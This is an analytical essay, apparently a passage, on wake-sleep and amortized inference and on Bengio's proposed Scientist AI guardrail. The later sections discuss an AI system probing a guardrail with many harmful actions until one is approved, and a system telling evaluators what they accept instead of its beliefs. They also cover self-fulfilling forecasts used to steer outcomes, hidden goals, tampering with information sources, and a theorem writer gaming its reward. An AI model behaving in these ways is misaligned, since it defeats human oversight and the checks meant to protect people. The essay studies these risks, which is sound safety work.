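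When the alarm is ringing, though, the corrections do not become small even after the network has learned the right answer. A network that correctly answers 0.154 still receives a correction of +0.846 for each fantasy with a fault and −0.154 for each one without. These corrections average to zero, so they produce no net learning, but each one moves the network away from the right answer. The size of the gradient is therefore a poor measure of how much the network has left to learn.

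Practice on mastered cases is also useful because it keeps shared parameters in place. If a network has to give the same answer whether or not the alarm rings, training it only on ringing alarms would move that answer to 0.154, which would be badly wrong for silent ones. Practice also helps if the generative model is still changing, because answers the network has already mastered may become wrong.

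How much the waste matters depends on why the network gets rare questions wrong. Hülskamp and colleagues divide a network's average error into three parts. Estimation error comes from having limited training examples and should vanish as their number grows. Approximation error comes from the network's limited capacity, and only a larger class of networks can reduce it. Optimization error arises because training doesn't find the best weights, and neither a bigger network nor longer training is certain to reduce it. Generating more fantasies can therefore make up for wasted practice but not for a lack of capacity.

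### What a small network gives up

Let P(x) be the probability of a query x in training, and D(x) the divergence between the network's answer and the posterior. Training minimizes the average of D over all queries. Dividing that average by P(x) shows how much one particular query counts:

D(x) + (1 / P(x)) × [sum of P(x′) D(x′) over all other queries x′]

For a single machine with a ringing alarm, the factor 1 / P(x) is 17. For five machines with all their alarms ringing, it is 1.5 million. The size of this factor doesn't matter if the network has enough capacity. If it doesn't have enough, training pulls the answer to a rare query towards whatever works for the common ones. Dasgupta compares this to regularization, which can help if the network's estimate for the rare query would otherwise be very noisy.

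Dasgupta and colleagues used this idea to explain errors in human judgment. They trained small networks on the kinds of questions participants had faced, without fitting any parameters to the human data, and checked whether the networks made similar mistakes.

Their largest comparison used 15 experiments from a meta-analysis by Benjamin. In these versions of the urn task described earlier, people revised their beliefs too little, especially when the sample was large or the urns were very different. The network with two hidden units reproduced all three findings, while the one with eight had almost none of these biases. This supports the idea that limited capacity contributes to the biases, but it doesn't show that rare queries do, because most of these experiments used a fairly even mix of questions.

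In another comparison, the network erred in the same direction as people, but by a different amount. Griffin and Tversky told participants that a spun coin favoured one side three times in five, and asked them to judge from a series of spins whether that side was heads. On a scale where 1 is correct, people gave the proportion of heads a weight of 0.81 and the number of spins a weight of 0.31. For the network, these weights were 0.67 and 0.48. Both underused the number of spins, but the network did so less.

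The most direct test of unfamiliar queries concerned belief bias, the tendency to reason better about believable numbers. Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on problems whose correct answers were either mostly high probabilities or mostly low ones. The networks' answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the exact posterior on new problems of the familiar kind, but only 0.14 on the unfamiliar kind. In an earlier study by Cohen and colleagues, people also did much better on medical and other everyday problems when the figures were realistic. But people may also have disbelieved the unrealistic figures, which the networks could not do.

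A network can also learn to ignore information that never varies in training. In a well-known problem, a witness says that the taxi in an accident was green, although 85% of the city's taxis are blue. People tend to neglect the 85%, but less so if they see versions of the problem with different percentages. The network showed the same difference in a more extreme form, ignoring the percentage completely when it never varied. The network matched people less well in a task about predicting the payoffs of slot machines, where its revisions levelled off much more than people's did when large ones were needed.

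These simulations are good evidence that the mix of training queries determines which errors a very small network makes. They are weaker evidence about the sleep phase, because Dasgupta and colleagues trained their networks with reverse KL and a known generative model, not on fantasies.

### Which changes of sampling preserve the answer

An obvious remedy is to practise rare cases more often. Whether this is safe depends on what one changes. Suppose a new distribution r(x) determines how often each observation occurs, while its cause still comes from the posterior p(z | x). The training loss becomes:

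E over r(x) of [KL(p(z | x) || q(z | x))] + a term that does not depend on q

The KL divergence is zero only if q equals the posterior, so a network with enough capacity still learns the posterior for every observation that has nonzero probability under r.

Now suppose instead that one changes the prior. The causes come from r(z), and the generative model then produces an observation from each cause as usual. By Bayes' rule, the best answer becomes:

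r(z) p(x | z) / [sum of r(z′) p(x | z′) over all causes z′]

This is the posterior of a different model, in which causes occur with frequencies r(z). The table shows how several changes affect the alarm example with one machine.

| How the training pairs are chosen | Share with a ringing alarm | Answer learned for a ringing alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fantasies | 5.85% | 0.154 |
| Ordinary fantasies, with most silent alarms discarded | 50% | 0.154 |
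| Fantasies in which half the machines have a fault | 47.5% | 0.947 |
| Pairs sampled in proportion to the square root of p(x, z) | 24% | 0.299 |

Discarding silent alarms and sampling more faults both make about half the alarms ring, but only discarding leaves the answer unchanged. The last row shows that flattening the distribution can also change the answer. Taking the square root of p(x) alone would not have changed it, but taking the square root of p(x, z) also makes the causes more equal in probability.

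One drawback of safe flattening is that a network with limited capacity loses accuracy on common cases. For the network that must give the same answer to every alarm, training on an equal mix of ringing and silent alarms changes that answer from 0.01 to 0.077. If users ask about ringing and silent alarms as often as each occurs, the average forward KL rises from 0.023 to 0.072. If half of their questions concern ringing alarms, it falls from 0.147 to 0.054. Flattening is therefore a good idea only if it brings the training questions closer to the ones users will ask.

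The other drawback is the extra computation. Getting an equal mix for one machine requires generating about 8.5 fantasies for each one kept, which is practical if generating takes much less computation than training. Finding five ringing alarms this way takes 1.5 million fantasies. One could write down the observation "five ringing alarms" directly, but would then have to draw its causes from the posterior, which is what the network is supposed to learn. The practical methods either accept an approximation to the posterior or change the prior and correct for the change.

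### Starting fantasies from real data

Contrastive wake-sleep is designed to make fantasies resemble real observations. Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced it in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* for a network whose top two layers have connections in both directions. The recognition network first infers the top-level causes of a real observation. A few rounds of Gibbs sampling then change these causes slightly, and the generative weights produce a new observation from them. The recognition network trains on the result.

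Bornschein and Bengio say the aim is to put the network's capacity where it matters most, near the training observations. The contrastive version also avoids the long sampling run in the top layers that such a model needs to produce an ordinary fantasy. According to Hinton and colleagues, it helps prevent the network from averaging between different explanations.

But if the network always picks one of two equally good explanations, the fantasies will also start from that one, and nothing in training will bring back the other. This follows from the rule about changing the prior. Without the Gibbs steps, causes occur in contrastive fantasies as often as the network proposes them, not as often as the generative model does, so a cause the network never proposes never appears. If the network answers correctly for a silent alarm but gives a fault probability of 0.01 for a ringing one, only 0.16%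 of the fantasies start with a fault, instead of 1%. A network trained on them would learn a fault probability of 0.028 for a ringing alarm, instead of 0.154.

Gibbs sampling in the top layers moves the causes back towards the generative model's own distribution, so more steps should reduce this bias. Hinton and colleagues used three steps for the first 100 passes through a set of handwritten digits, six for the next 100 and ten for the last 100. Each increase noticeably reduced the error on validation data. The 300 passes reduced the test error of their best network from 2.49% to 1.39%. However, the generative weights were also improving, and the researchers didn't compare the method with ordinary fantasies, so it's unclear how much the real starting points contributed.

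### Changing the prior and correcting for it

Researchers who work with simulators often want the posterior for one particular observation. Most causes drawn from the prior produce nothing like that observation, so sequential neural posterior estimation draws causes from a narrower distribution, called a proposal, which it refines over several rounds. *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2019) points out that a network trained this way learns the "proposal posterior", which would be the correct posterior only if the proposal were the prior.

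*Bayesian model comparison for simulation-based inference* (2022) describes three ways to recover the true posterior. They are easiest to see when half the machines have a fault and the network learns a probability of 0.947, or odds of 18 to 1.

The simplest fix is to correct the answer after training. The real odds of a fault are 1 to 99, but in training they were 1 to 1, so dividing the network's odds of 18 by 99 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of 0.154. With continuous causes, the division has a simple solution only for certain distributions, such as Gaussians, which limits the choice of proposal and the form of the network's answers.

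Another way is to weight each training pair by p(z) / r(z), here 0.02 for a fault and 1.98 for no fault. This works with any kind of network or proposal. But *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) warns that if the proposal matches the prior poorly, the weights vary greatly and make the training loss very noisy.

This quickly becomes a problem in the alarm example. For one machine, the weighted method needs about a third as many fantasies as ordinary sampling to estimate the answer for a ringing alarm equally well. With five machines, each faulty in half the fantasies, all five alarms ring in one fantasy out of 41, about 35,000 times as often as with ordinary sampling. Yet a network that learns a separate answer for each pattern of alarms would need about 2.6 times as many fantasies as it would with ordinary sampling. Nearly all the extra examples contain several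 faults and have tiny weights, while the few examples that matter most have large weights.

The remaining method builds the correction into the loss. In the alarm example, the program would multiply the network's odds by 99 before comparing them with the training pairs. The loss is then lowest when the network's own odds are 18 / 99, so the network learns the probability 0.154 directly and no pair needs a large weight. With continuous causes, the correction involves an integral over every possible cause, which the method replaces with a sum over a small set of candidates.

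These methods were designed for questions about one observation, and a network that concentrates on that observation may become less accurate on others. Wake-sleep would need a proposal that covers many kinds of unusual observation at once.

### Searching where the network is wrong

GFlowNets, which build an answer through a series of choices, allow more freedom in sampling. Their trajectory balance loss is zero for every path at the exact posterior, so the posterior remains optimal however often each path is sampled. Half the training samples can therefore involve faults without teaching the network that half of all machines are faulty.

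Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, use this freedom to look for the network's mistakes. Common exploration methods make random changes to the network's choices or replay earlier samples, so they mostly find answers close to those the network already proposes. Kim and colleagues instead train a second GFlowNet, the Teacher, to produce answers on which the first, the Student, has a high loss.

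In the earlier GFlowNet example, the loss was 0 for "no fault" and 8.4 for "fault", which the network rarely sampled. The Teacher's reward starts from this loss and multiplies it by 20 if the Student proposes the answer too rarely. This gives "fault" a value of 167, so the Teacher would propose it almost every time. Another term favours answers with a high p(x, z), so that the Teacher doesn't focus on mistakes about very improbable answers. The Student trains on a mixture of its own samples, the Teacher's samples and stored examples.

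A proposer rewarded for high sleep loss would keep choosing ringing alarms. The Teacher avoids this because trajectory balance loss falls to zero once there is nothing left to learn.

The method requires a value for p(x, z), whereas the sleep phase only has to run the generative model forwards. The method also requires training a second network, the Teacher, whose target changes as the Student improves. To help the Teacher track this target, Kim and colleagues add a local search that takes apart some of its answers, rebuilds them, and keeps the changes that increase the reward.

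They report better coverage of the possible answers and more efficient training on an artificial exploration problem, two continuous sampling problems and four biochemical design tasks. In every task, the scores were fixed and the Teacher chose which answers to train on, not which questions. If the Teacher also chose the observations, the posterior would still be the best solution, because its loss is zero for every observation. If the generative model were learning at the same time, the Teacher would have to adapt to changes in both that model and the inference network.

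No training scheme can cover every unusual question, so another option is to do extra computation when one arrives. This gives up some of the speed of amortized inference, but only for the questions that need it. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) trains a network to infer the rules that generated a fractal image. The network works best when new images share structure with its training data, but on a benchmark that broke several of its assumptions at once, its answers were still a useful starting point for further optimization. The refined answers matched the average accuracy of a leading method that optimizes each image separately, and had fewer outright failures, although that method fitted most individual images more closely.

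### The missing measurements

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured an inference network's error separately for common and rare queries, and for easy and hard ones, during wake-sleep training. That would be the direct way to settle whether self-generated questions favour what is already easy. The closest results come from systems that differ from this setup in some important way.

*SelectPFN* (2026) trains a network on artificial datasets to identify which variables matter in a regression, and compares its answers with exact ones on problems small enough to enumerate. The program that generates the datasets is fixed, so this is not wake-sleep training. The average error in the probability that a variable matters was 0.047 early in training, 0.037 later, and 0.028 for a larger network. The larger network chose exactly the right set of variables in 84.6% of tasks, and agreement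 fell as the number of relevant variables grew. This drop does not clearly show that harder queries have larger errors, because a single wrong variable makes the whole set count as wrong, and 95.8% of the individual variables agreed. Many of the disagreements were also near-ties, where a mistake has little effect.

Hewitt and colleagues tested wake-sleep methods on an easy and a hard version of their image task. When the methods kept a memory of good answers, training on fantasies instead of real images gave worse results only on the hard version, which suggests that difficulty matters. But with ten guesses per step and no memory, training on fantasies left an error of 3.12 even on the easy version, compared with 0.09 for training on real images, so difficulty isn't the only reason that fantasies can do worse. However, these scores measure errors in the learned generative model, and the easy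 and hard versions are whole tasks, not individual queries.

The gap exists partly because measuring the error requires the correct posterior, which Hülskamp and colleagues note is unavailable except in simple cases. Comparing several networks trained from different starting points can reveal some errors, since at most one of two conflicting answers is right. But all the networks may make the same mistake on a query that none of them was trained on.

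The five machines with an occasional power surge would be enough for a first test, because they have only 32 patterns of alarms and the exact posterior for each is easy to compute. One could train the generative model and the inference network together, using ordinary fantasies, real observations and a flattened mixture in turn, and record the forward KL for every pattern. Repeating this with networks of different sizes would distinguish errors caused by too little practice from errors caused by too little capacity. To separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, the model would also need some common patterns whose causes are hard to infer.

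## Can a scientist AI be trained on its own questions?

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate the probability of almost any statement, from a mathematical conjecture to a forecast that an action will cause harm. Its designers want it to have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, who co-developed reweighted wake-sleep, leads the work and founded the non-profit LawZero to build it. One planned use is as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. People would then rely directly on its probabilities, so it matters which questions it is trained on.

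### Questions limited only by computation

The idea dates from 2023, when Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, proposed separating a system's knowledge from its ability to answer questions. A compact world model would hold the knowledge, and a much larger inference machine would learn to give answers consistent with it. The world model can learn how the world works only from real data, so a large one could easily overfit. The inference machine can learn from "internal queries" to the world model, and only computation limits their number, so Bengio and Hu expected that even a very large inference machine would not easily overfit. They thought language models are unreliable partly because a single network does both jobs.

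*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* turned this into a design in 2025. The world model generates pieces of theories, each describing some variables, their values and the causal links between them. The inference machine trains on these samples, as in the sleep phase of wake-sleep but on a much larger scale. It could in principle learn from them alone, although the design also allows real data.

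Unlike a model fitted by maximum likelihood, the world model keeps several theories at once. Suppose engineers have records of alarms but have never opened a machine. In one theory, faults set off alarms, and the probability of a fault given a ringing alarm is 0.154. In another, alarms ring at random on 5.85% of days, and that probability is 0.01. Both theories predict the records equally well. If they are also equally probable beforehand, half of the invented ringing alarms come from each, and the inference machine learns the average, 0.082. A maximum likelihood fit could end up with either theory alone, which would be dangerous if only the other theory predicted harm.

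The 2025 paper's main analogy, the board game Go, supports the claim that a small amount of knowledge can generate a vast amount of useful practice. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules, which gave it more varied experience than records of human games could. Physics is similar, since its equations are short but predicting the properties of a molecule can take a computationally intensive simulation.

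Unlimited practice is not always enough for a network to learn a task, as the example of factoring products of large primes showed. Go happens to be a task that networks can learn.

More importantly, the rules of Go are known, so every simulated game is a real game of Go, whereas a world model has to be learned. If that model is wrong, more examples from it only make the inference machine approximate the wrong model more accurately. The 2025 paper acknowledges that model-based methods lead in games and simulated environments but have been less successful where the model must be learned.

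Self-play in Go also helps choose the questions, because strong play leads to the positions that strong players need to understand. The Scientist AI has no opponent to direct its practice.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The latest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system with two learned parts, a Predictor and an Explainer. The Predictor, Q, answers a query (x, y) with Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true if statement x is. Statements can be in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The query family is a fixed set of these pairs. Each pair is limited in length, but the set is still enormous. If x can affirm, deny or leave out each of thirty yes-or-no statements, there are about 200 trillion possible versions of x.

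Before training, a process called contextualization labels every record in the data as either a fact or a communication act. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts, while most text counts as communication acts. For example, "The technician wrote that machine 3 has a fault" is true if the technician wrote it, whether or not the machine has a fault.

The correct answer to a query is the Bayesian posterior given the n records in the dataset D_n:

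P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world, meant to favour models with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero when Q equals P_n on every query and positive otherwise, but they do not commit to a particular one.

The Explainer proposes latent statements that could help answer a query. For the technician's note, it must propose "machine 3 has a fault", and it might add "the technician misread the display". The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is, so its training includes claims that nobody has verified. In use, the Predictor can answer immediately or average its answers over several sets of latent statements, much as working through a proof sketch can make someone more confident in a conjecture.

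Unlike wake-sleep fantasies, the Explainer's questions do not come with their answers. The answers come from the Predictor, which is still learning.

Training can still check whether the answers fit together. Suppose that when an alarm rings, a faulty machine breaks down the next day with probability 0.5 and a sound one with probability 0.02. If the Predictor gives a fault a probability of 0.154, its probability of a breakdown should be:

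0.154 × 0.5 + 0.846 × 0.02 = 0.094

If it answers 0.2 instead, either lowering that answer to 0.094 or raising the probability of a fault to 0.375 would remove the inconsistency.

Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective that controls which answer changes:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past covers the data and their causes, and Q_future covers later events. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the answers about the past as constants in the second term, so the system cannot revise its explanation of the past to suit a forecast. In the example, the fault is already present and the breakdown is in the future, so only the breakdown answer can change, and it falls to 0.094.

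The stop-gradient does not correct a wrong explanation. If the first term had led the Predictor to a fault probability of 0.375, the second term would train it to forecast a breakdown with probability 0.2. The construction also assumes that the same causal laws govern the past and the future.

### From a unique optimum to trustworthy answers

A unique optimum means that two Predictors with different answers cannot both have a perfect score. But real training stops short of a perfect score, and the remaining errors could fall on the queries that matter most.

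Bengio and colleagues deal with this through an assumption (Assumption 4.13). Let λ_n be the distribution of queries that the system receives in use, and Q_t the Predictor after t training steps. They assume that there is a margin δ_t, shrinking to zero, such that:

λ_n(queries for which |Q_t(y | x) − P_n(y | x)| > δ_t) → 0

The assumption means that, with enough training, almost every answer users receive is close to the posterior. They then prove that confident errors become rare, such as answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Such an answer is wrong by more than 0.05, so once δ_t falls below 0.05, the assumption already implies that these errors become vanishingly rare.

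The same reasoning extends to events that nobody can predict with certainty, such as future harm. "Will this action cause harm?" may have no knowable answer, but the data and the prior determine the answer to "Is the posterior probability of harm below 0.05?" If the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, an estimate below 0.03 is enough to answer yes to the second question.

Bengio and colleagues call the guarantee "distributional" because it limits how often errors occur without ruling them out for any particular query. After finite training, a Predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to an established scientific theory that fails in an experiment under new conditions.

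How rare these errors are in use depends on how well the training queries match the users' queries. If M is the largest ratio of a query's frequency in use to its frequency in training, the share of wrong answers in use is at most M times the share in training. Five independent alarms ring together in one ordinary fantasy out of 1.5 million, so if half of the engineers' questions concern that pattern, M is at least 730,000. To guarantee that fewer than 10% of answers in use are wrong, the share in training would have to be below one in seven million. Any finite M is acceptable with unlimited training, so a guarantee about the limit can hold while a real system still fails on important queries.

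The 2026 paper gives little guidance on choosing the training queries. Requirement 5.17 defines J as an average over a training distribution π, separate from λ_n, and reserves at least a share τ_s of π for queries about harm. It also requires π to give equal weight to queries that differ only by swapping futures the prior treats as equivalent. But it sets no value for τ_s and does not say how to divide that share among the harm queries. If τ_s were 10% and there were ten million equally weighted harm queries, each would make up one in 100 million training queries. The paper's list of future work includes approximating the posterior efficiently, with calibrated uncertainty, but not choosing π.

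The 2025 paper suggests practising where the current approximation is poor, as the Teacher network does for GFlowNets. However, it concludes that no search can guarantee finding every good theory, and compares the task to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, it would include every theory that human scientists have already proposed.

A guardrail faces an additional problem, because the AI system it monitors can influence which queries it receives. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000 and its errors are independent, an AI system that tries 10,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", since no guardrail is perfect. He proposes having the Predictor estimate its own errors and reject queries on which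 it is unreliable. LawZero also plans to train its own agent together with the guardrail, so that the agent does not learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

### Answers that are consistent but wrong

A system that checks its answers only against each other could settle on answers that are consistent but false, such as a fault probability of 0.375 and a breakdown probability of 0.2. The designers reply that the objective also ties the answers to the data and the prior, so only one consistent set remains at the optimum.

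That set can still be wrong. In the example with two theories, more alarm records would not move the answer from 0.082, because both theories predict the records equally well. The preference for short theories could make the answer worse. If the theory of random alarms takes three fewer bits to write down, it starts out eight times as probable as the other, and the answer falls to 0.026. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken when data are insufficient. They call a Predictor honest if it reports the posterior faithfully, and their accuracy argument assumes that the data become informative enough as they accumulate.

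*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested how closely consistency and accuracy go together in seven current language models, none of which had Scientist AI training. In one item, three sources reported on whether a factory would close. The model estimated the probability of closure directly. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability that one newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper was careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper was careful was 0.258. The correct probability of closure was 0.114 if it was careful and 0.374 if it was careless, which gives an overall probability of 0.307. A consistent model's direct estimate would match the overall probability calculated from its other three estimates.

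The table shows the average gap between the direct and combined answers, and the average error of each. All figures are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Gap between answers | Error of direct answer | Error of combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
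| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The two most consistent models had errors more than three times as large as their inconsistencies. Some of this error comes from items that describe probabilities with words such as "usually", which the models may not translate into the numbers behind the item. Inconsistency was still a useful warning sign, because one can measure it without knowing the right answer, and within every model larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62).

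Potash's results are less encouraging for the plan to average over latent statements. Combining the estimates reduced the average error for only three of the seven models, and by at most 0.07. For some models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, part of the inconsistency persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again would not remove that part. Training for consistency might improve both results, but we can't tell from these models.

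### Impossible and nearly impossible questions

The posterior is undefined if a query's context is impossible. P(y | x) is the probability that x and y are both true divided by the probability that x is true. If x cannot be true, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this as a safety problem as well as a technical one, because if training does not determine an answer, some hidden process in the network could choose it to influence people.

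The proposed solution is to ask only consistent questions. The 2026 paper likewise defines the posterior only where the context has a positive probability given the data. A contradiction such as "the alarm is ringing and the alarm is silent" is easy to reject, but some contradictions follow only from combining hundreds of statements, and no known method finds these quickly in every case.

A context that is very improbable but not impossible has a correct answer, but that answer is hard to learn. If a context has a probability of one in a trillion, an error of half a trillionth in the joint probability of x and y changes the answer by 0.5. This affects one of the project's own safety measures. To keep the system from influencing the world through its answers, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw them. Such a question may describe a situation that conflicts with the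 training data. The 2026 version instead represents publishing an answer as an intervention, which changes the model's predictions about the future but not its beliefs about the past.

### Theories that make inference cheap

To judge a theory, the system has to estimate how probable the theory makes the data, which usually means summing over many unobserved causes. In the 2025 design, the inference machine can approximate this sum. If a theory makes inference difficult, the approximation tends to be too low, and the theory appears less probable than it is. The world model will therefore be biased toward theories that make inference easy.

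According to the 2025 paper, this is partly useful. Quantum physics describes molecules more accurately than chemistry does, but the calculations quickly become impractical, so a system with limited computation should often prefer the chemical theory. For larger systems, biology replaces chemistry for the same reason.

The alarm example shows how the same preference can mislead. An inference machine that always gives a fault a probability of 0.01 underestimates the log probability of each observation by an average of 0.020 under the correct theory, but not under the random-alarm theory. After 1,000 observations, this error would inflate the odds of the random-alarm theory over the correct one by a factor of about 600 million. Wake-sleep training has the same feedback problem.

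Choosing chemistry over quantum physics is harmless if the system treats chemistry as an approximation. In the alarm example, however, the system would assign high probability to a false theory. The 2026 version improves on this by defining the target posterior without regard to computing requirements, so a preference for theories that need less computation counts as an error that more computation should reduce. Until that error is reduced, Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. These precautions work only if the system's estimate of its own uncertainty does not have the same bias.

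### Statements whose meaning shifts

The Predictor learns about many latent statements without labels showing whether they are true. "The machine has a fault" could therefore come to mean "an engineer would report a fault". These meanings agree whenever engineers are right, but differ when a machine has a crack that no engineer can see. This is a form of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a system to report what it knows about things its developers cannot observe.

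In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that predicts what evaluators would accept can give the same answers in training as one that reports its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI.

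Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement's meaning is constrained by everything it helps explain, including measurements, translations, contradictions and claims by many people. A single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain what many sources say about that compound. A distorted meaning would need a longer description and fit the rest of the data worse.

This reply is strongest where measurements are plentiful. Where nearly all the evidence is what people say, "most experts believe this" may explain the data as well as "this is true". The theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows only that feedback on behaviour cannot rule out a shift in meaning, not that one will happen. A preference for short explanations might still favour the intended meaning, but the 2026 paper supports this with informal arguments and says it needs testing. One proposed test is to ask about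 the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and others check whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) conceded that a shift in the meaning of the latent statements could not be completely ruled out. Bengio suggested checking whether the statements mean what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. This check could detect a large shift, but it would be weakest where the truth differs from what people say, because ordinary language models also learned from human text.

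### Does choosing questions bring back goals?

A component that chooses its own questions can develop strategies that nobody intended. Bailey and colleagues trained a theorem writer without a guide, and it learned to earn its reward by writing needlessly long statements. That behaviour affected only the training tasks, but the Scientist AI's designers worry about systems that learn to influence the world.

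Rewarding accuracy after deployment could have that effect. When an alarm rings, even a perfect forecast of whether the machine has a fault has an average loss of 0.43, because the outcome is uncertain. If the forecast leads engineers to scrap every machine with a ringing alarm, there is nothing left to predict and the loss falls to zero. A system rewarded for low loss in use would therefore earn more reward by making the world more predictable. In the same 2025 talk, Bengio rules out training on future prediction errors for this reason, whether the system encounters or only anticipates them.

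The 2026 paper makes this a general rule. Training uses a fixed dataset, and nothing may reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training may include questions about the consequences of actions, as long as the Predictor's score depends only on how well its answers match the posterior. Learned components that choose which tools to use must likewise be judged by how much they lower J, not by their effects on the world. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder for it to pursue a plan over time.

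Under these rules, choosing a question because practising it leads to a preferred outcome would give the system a goal in the world, whereas choosing it because the current answer is inaccurate would not by itself.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If two possible futures are equivalent under the prior, swapping them must not affect training. They illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right at random, with odds that depend on the published forecast. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-fulfilling, so a Predictor could steer the marker by choosing its forecast. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically cannot steer the marker to a point on the right from every starting position, but it could still steer it to the centre, because that goal is symmetric. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues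 acknowledge that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

Their safety theorem addresses a different possibility, that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. It bounds the probability of this at any training step by a product:

C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar loss. C_bad limits how much training can raise that share. The theorem assumes C_bad is finite, and the bound is useful only if the product of R_shell and C_bad is small.

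To suggest how small R_shell might be, the authors imagine a chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, where harming each user takes 100 wrongly approved replies. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, which would be unrealistic for neural networks because they share parameters between queries. One false belief that a certain kind of reply is harmless could cause all 10,000 mistakes. The authors agree that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare and that training would not favour it.

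*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a theory with a hidden agenda needs a longer description. Ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable under the prior. This penalty applies to the theories the system considers, but a hidden goal could also arise in the network's weights. Bengio and colleagues recognize this and rely on the safety theorem to cover it.

People can still use the Predictor to pursue a goal by asking how likely each of several actions is to achieve it and then choosing the best one. The designers address this by putting such goals in separate code that people can inspect and having the guardrail check each action.

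The rule also has to hold across successive versions of the system. Developers may add observations made after deployment to the dataset for a later training run, but they may not choose between Predictors based on how their deployment turned out. A company would find that difficult, because it would normally keep the design that had served its customers best.

### Questions put to the world

The 2025 paper also proposes an experiment generator, whose questions go to the real world instead of the world model. The answers can therefore contain new information. Its aim is to find experiments that distinguish between competing theories, and training works as follows:

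1. The generator proposes an experiment.
2. The world model samples a theory that is relevant to it.
3. The system samples an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and that someone performs the experiment.
4. From many such samples, a separate network learns to estimate how much information each experiment would provide about the theories.
5. The generator, trained as a GFlowNet, learns to propose informative experiments more often.

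Suppose the two theories of the alarm are equally probable. Opening a machine with a ringing alarm reveals a fault with probability 0.154 under the first theory and 0.01 under the second. The expected information gain is the entropy of the outcome when its probabilities are averaged over both theories, minus the average of its entropies under each theory. This gain is 0.041 for a machine with a ringing alarm, about twenty times the 0.002 for a machine with a silent one. Recording more alarms has a gain of zero. If the first theory is true, about ten inspections of machines with ringing alarms would typically be enough to favour it by 20 to 1, compared with about 23 for the second theory if that is true.

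Unlike a reward for high loss, information gain disappears once there is nothing left to learn about the theories. If the first theory were known to be true, the outcome of each inspection would still be uncertain, but the information gain would be zero.

The generator can only search for differences between theories the system has already produced. If no theory includes the power surge that sets off all the alarms at once, nothing leads the system to propose an experiment that would reveal it. The system also estimates information gain from simulated outcomes, so errors in its world model affect which experiments look useful.

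An experiment generator comes closer to having a goal than the Predictor does, since it seeks information and its proposals affect the world. The 2025 paper suggests that such a system might tamper with its sources of information. The paper proposes excluding experiments that involve such tampering, using the Scientist AI as a guardrail against dangerous or unethical proposals, and having people perform or simulate the experiments.

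### From theory to a working system

The 2026 paper is theoretical and has no experiments. It sets requirements for contextualization but does not provide a finished algorithm. It also leaves open whether the proposed split between past and future losses satisfies the formal condition on swapping futures.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, given before that paper appeared, Bengio said LawZero planned to build a rough early version that the mathematical guarantees would probably not cover. The first demonstrations would use small models or fine-tune existing ones. They would have to show that the method makes models more honest without making them less capable than others of the same size. Bengio expected training to cost about as much as it does for current models, but said building a competitive agent would take more computing power than LawZero could afford.

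Fine-tuning an existing language model would test only part of the proposal. Bengio and colleagues do not want the final Predictor to start from such a model, because it might inherit human-like goals from human text. They say fine-tuning experiments could still provide evidence about safety and reasoning.

Scaling up the world model is another challenge. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had used these methods to infer theories only in specific domains, where the descriptions were so short that networks much smaller than the largest language models could generate them.
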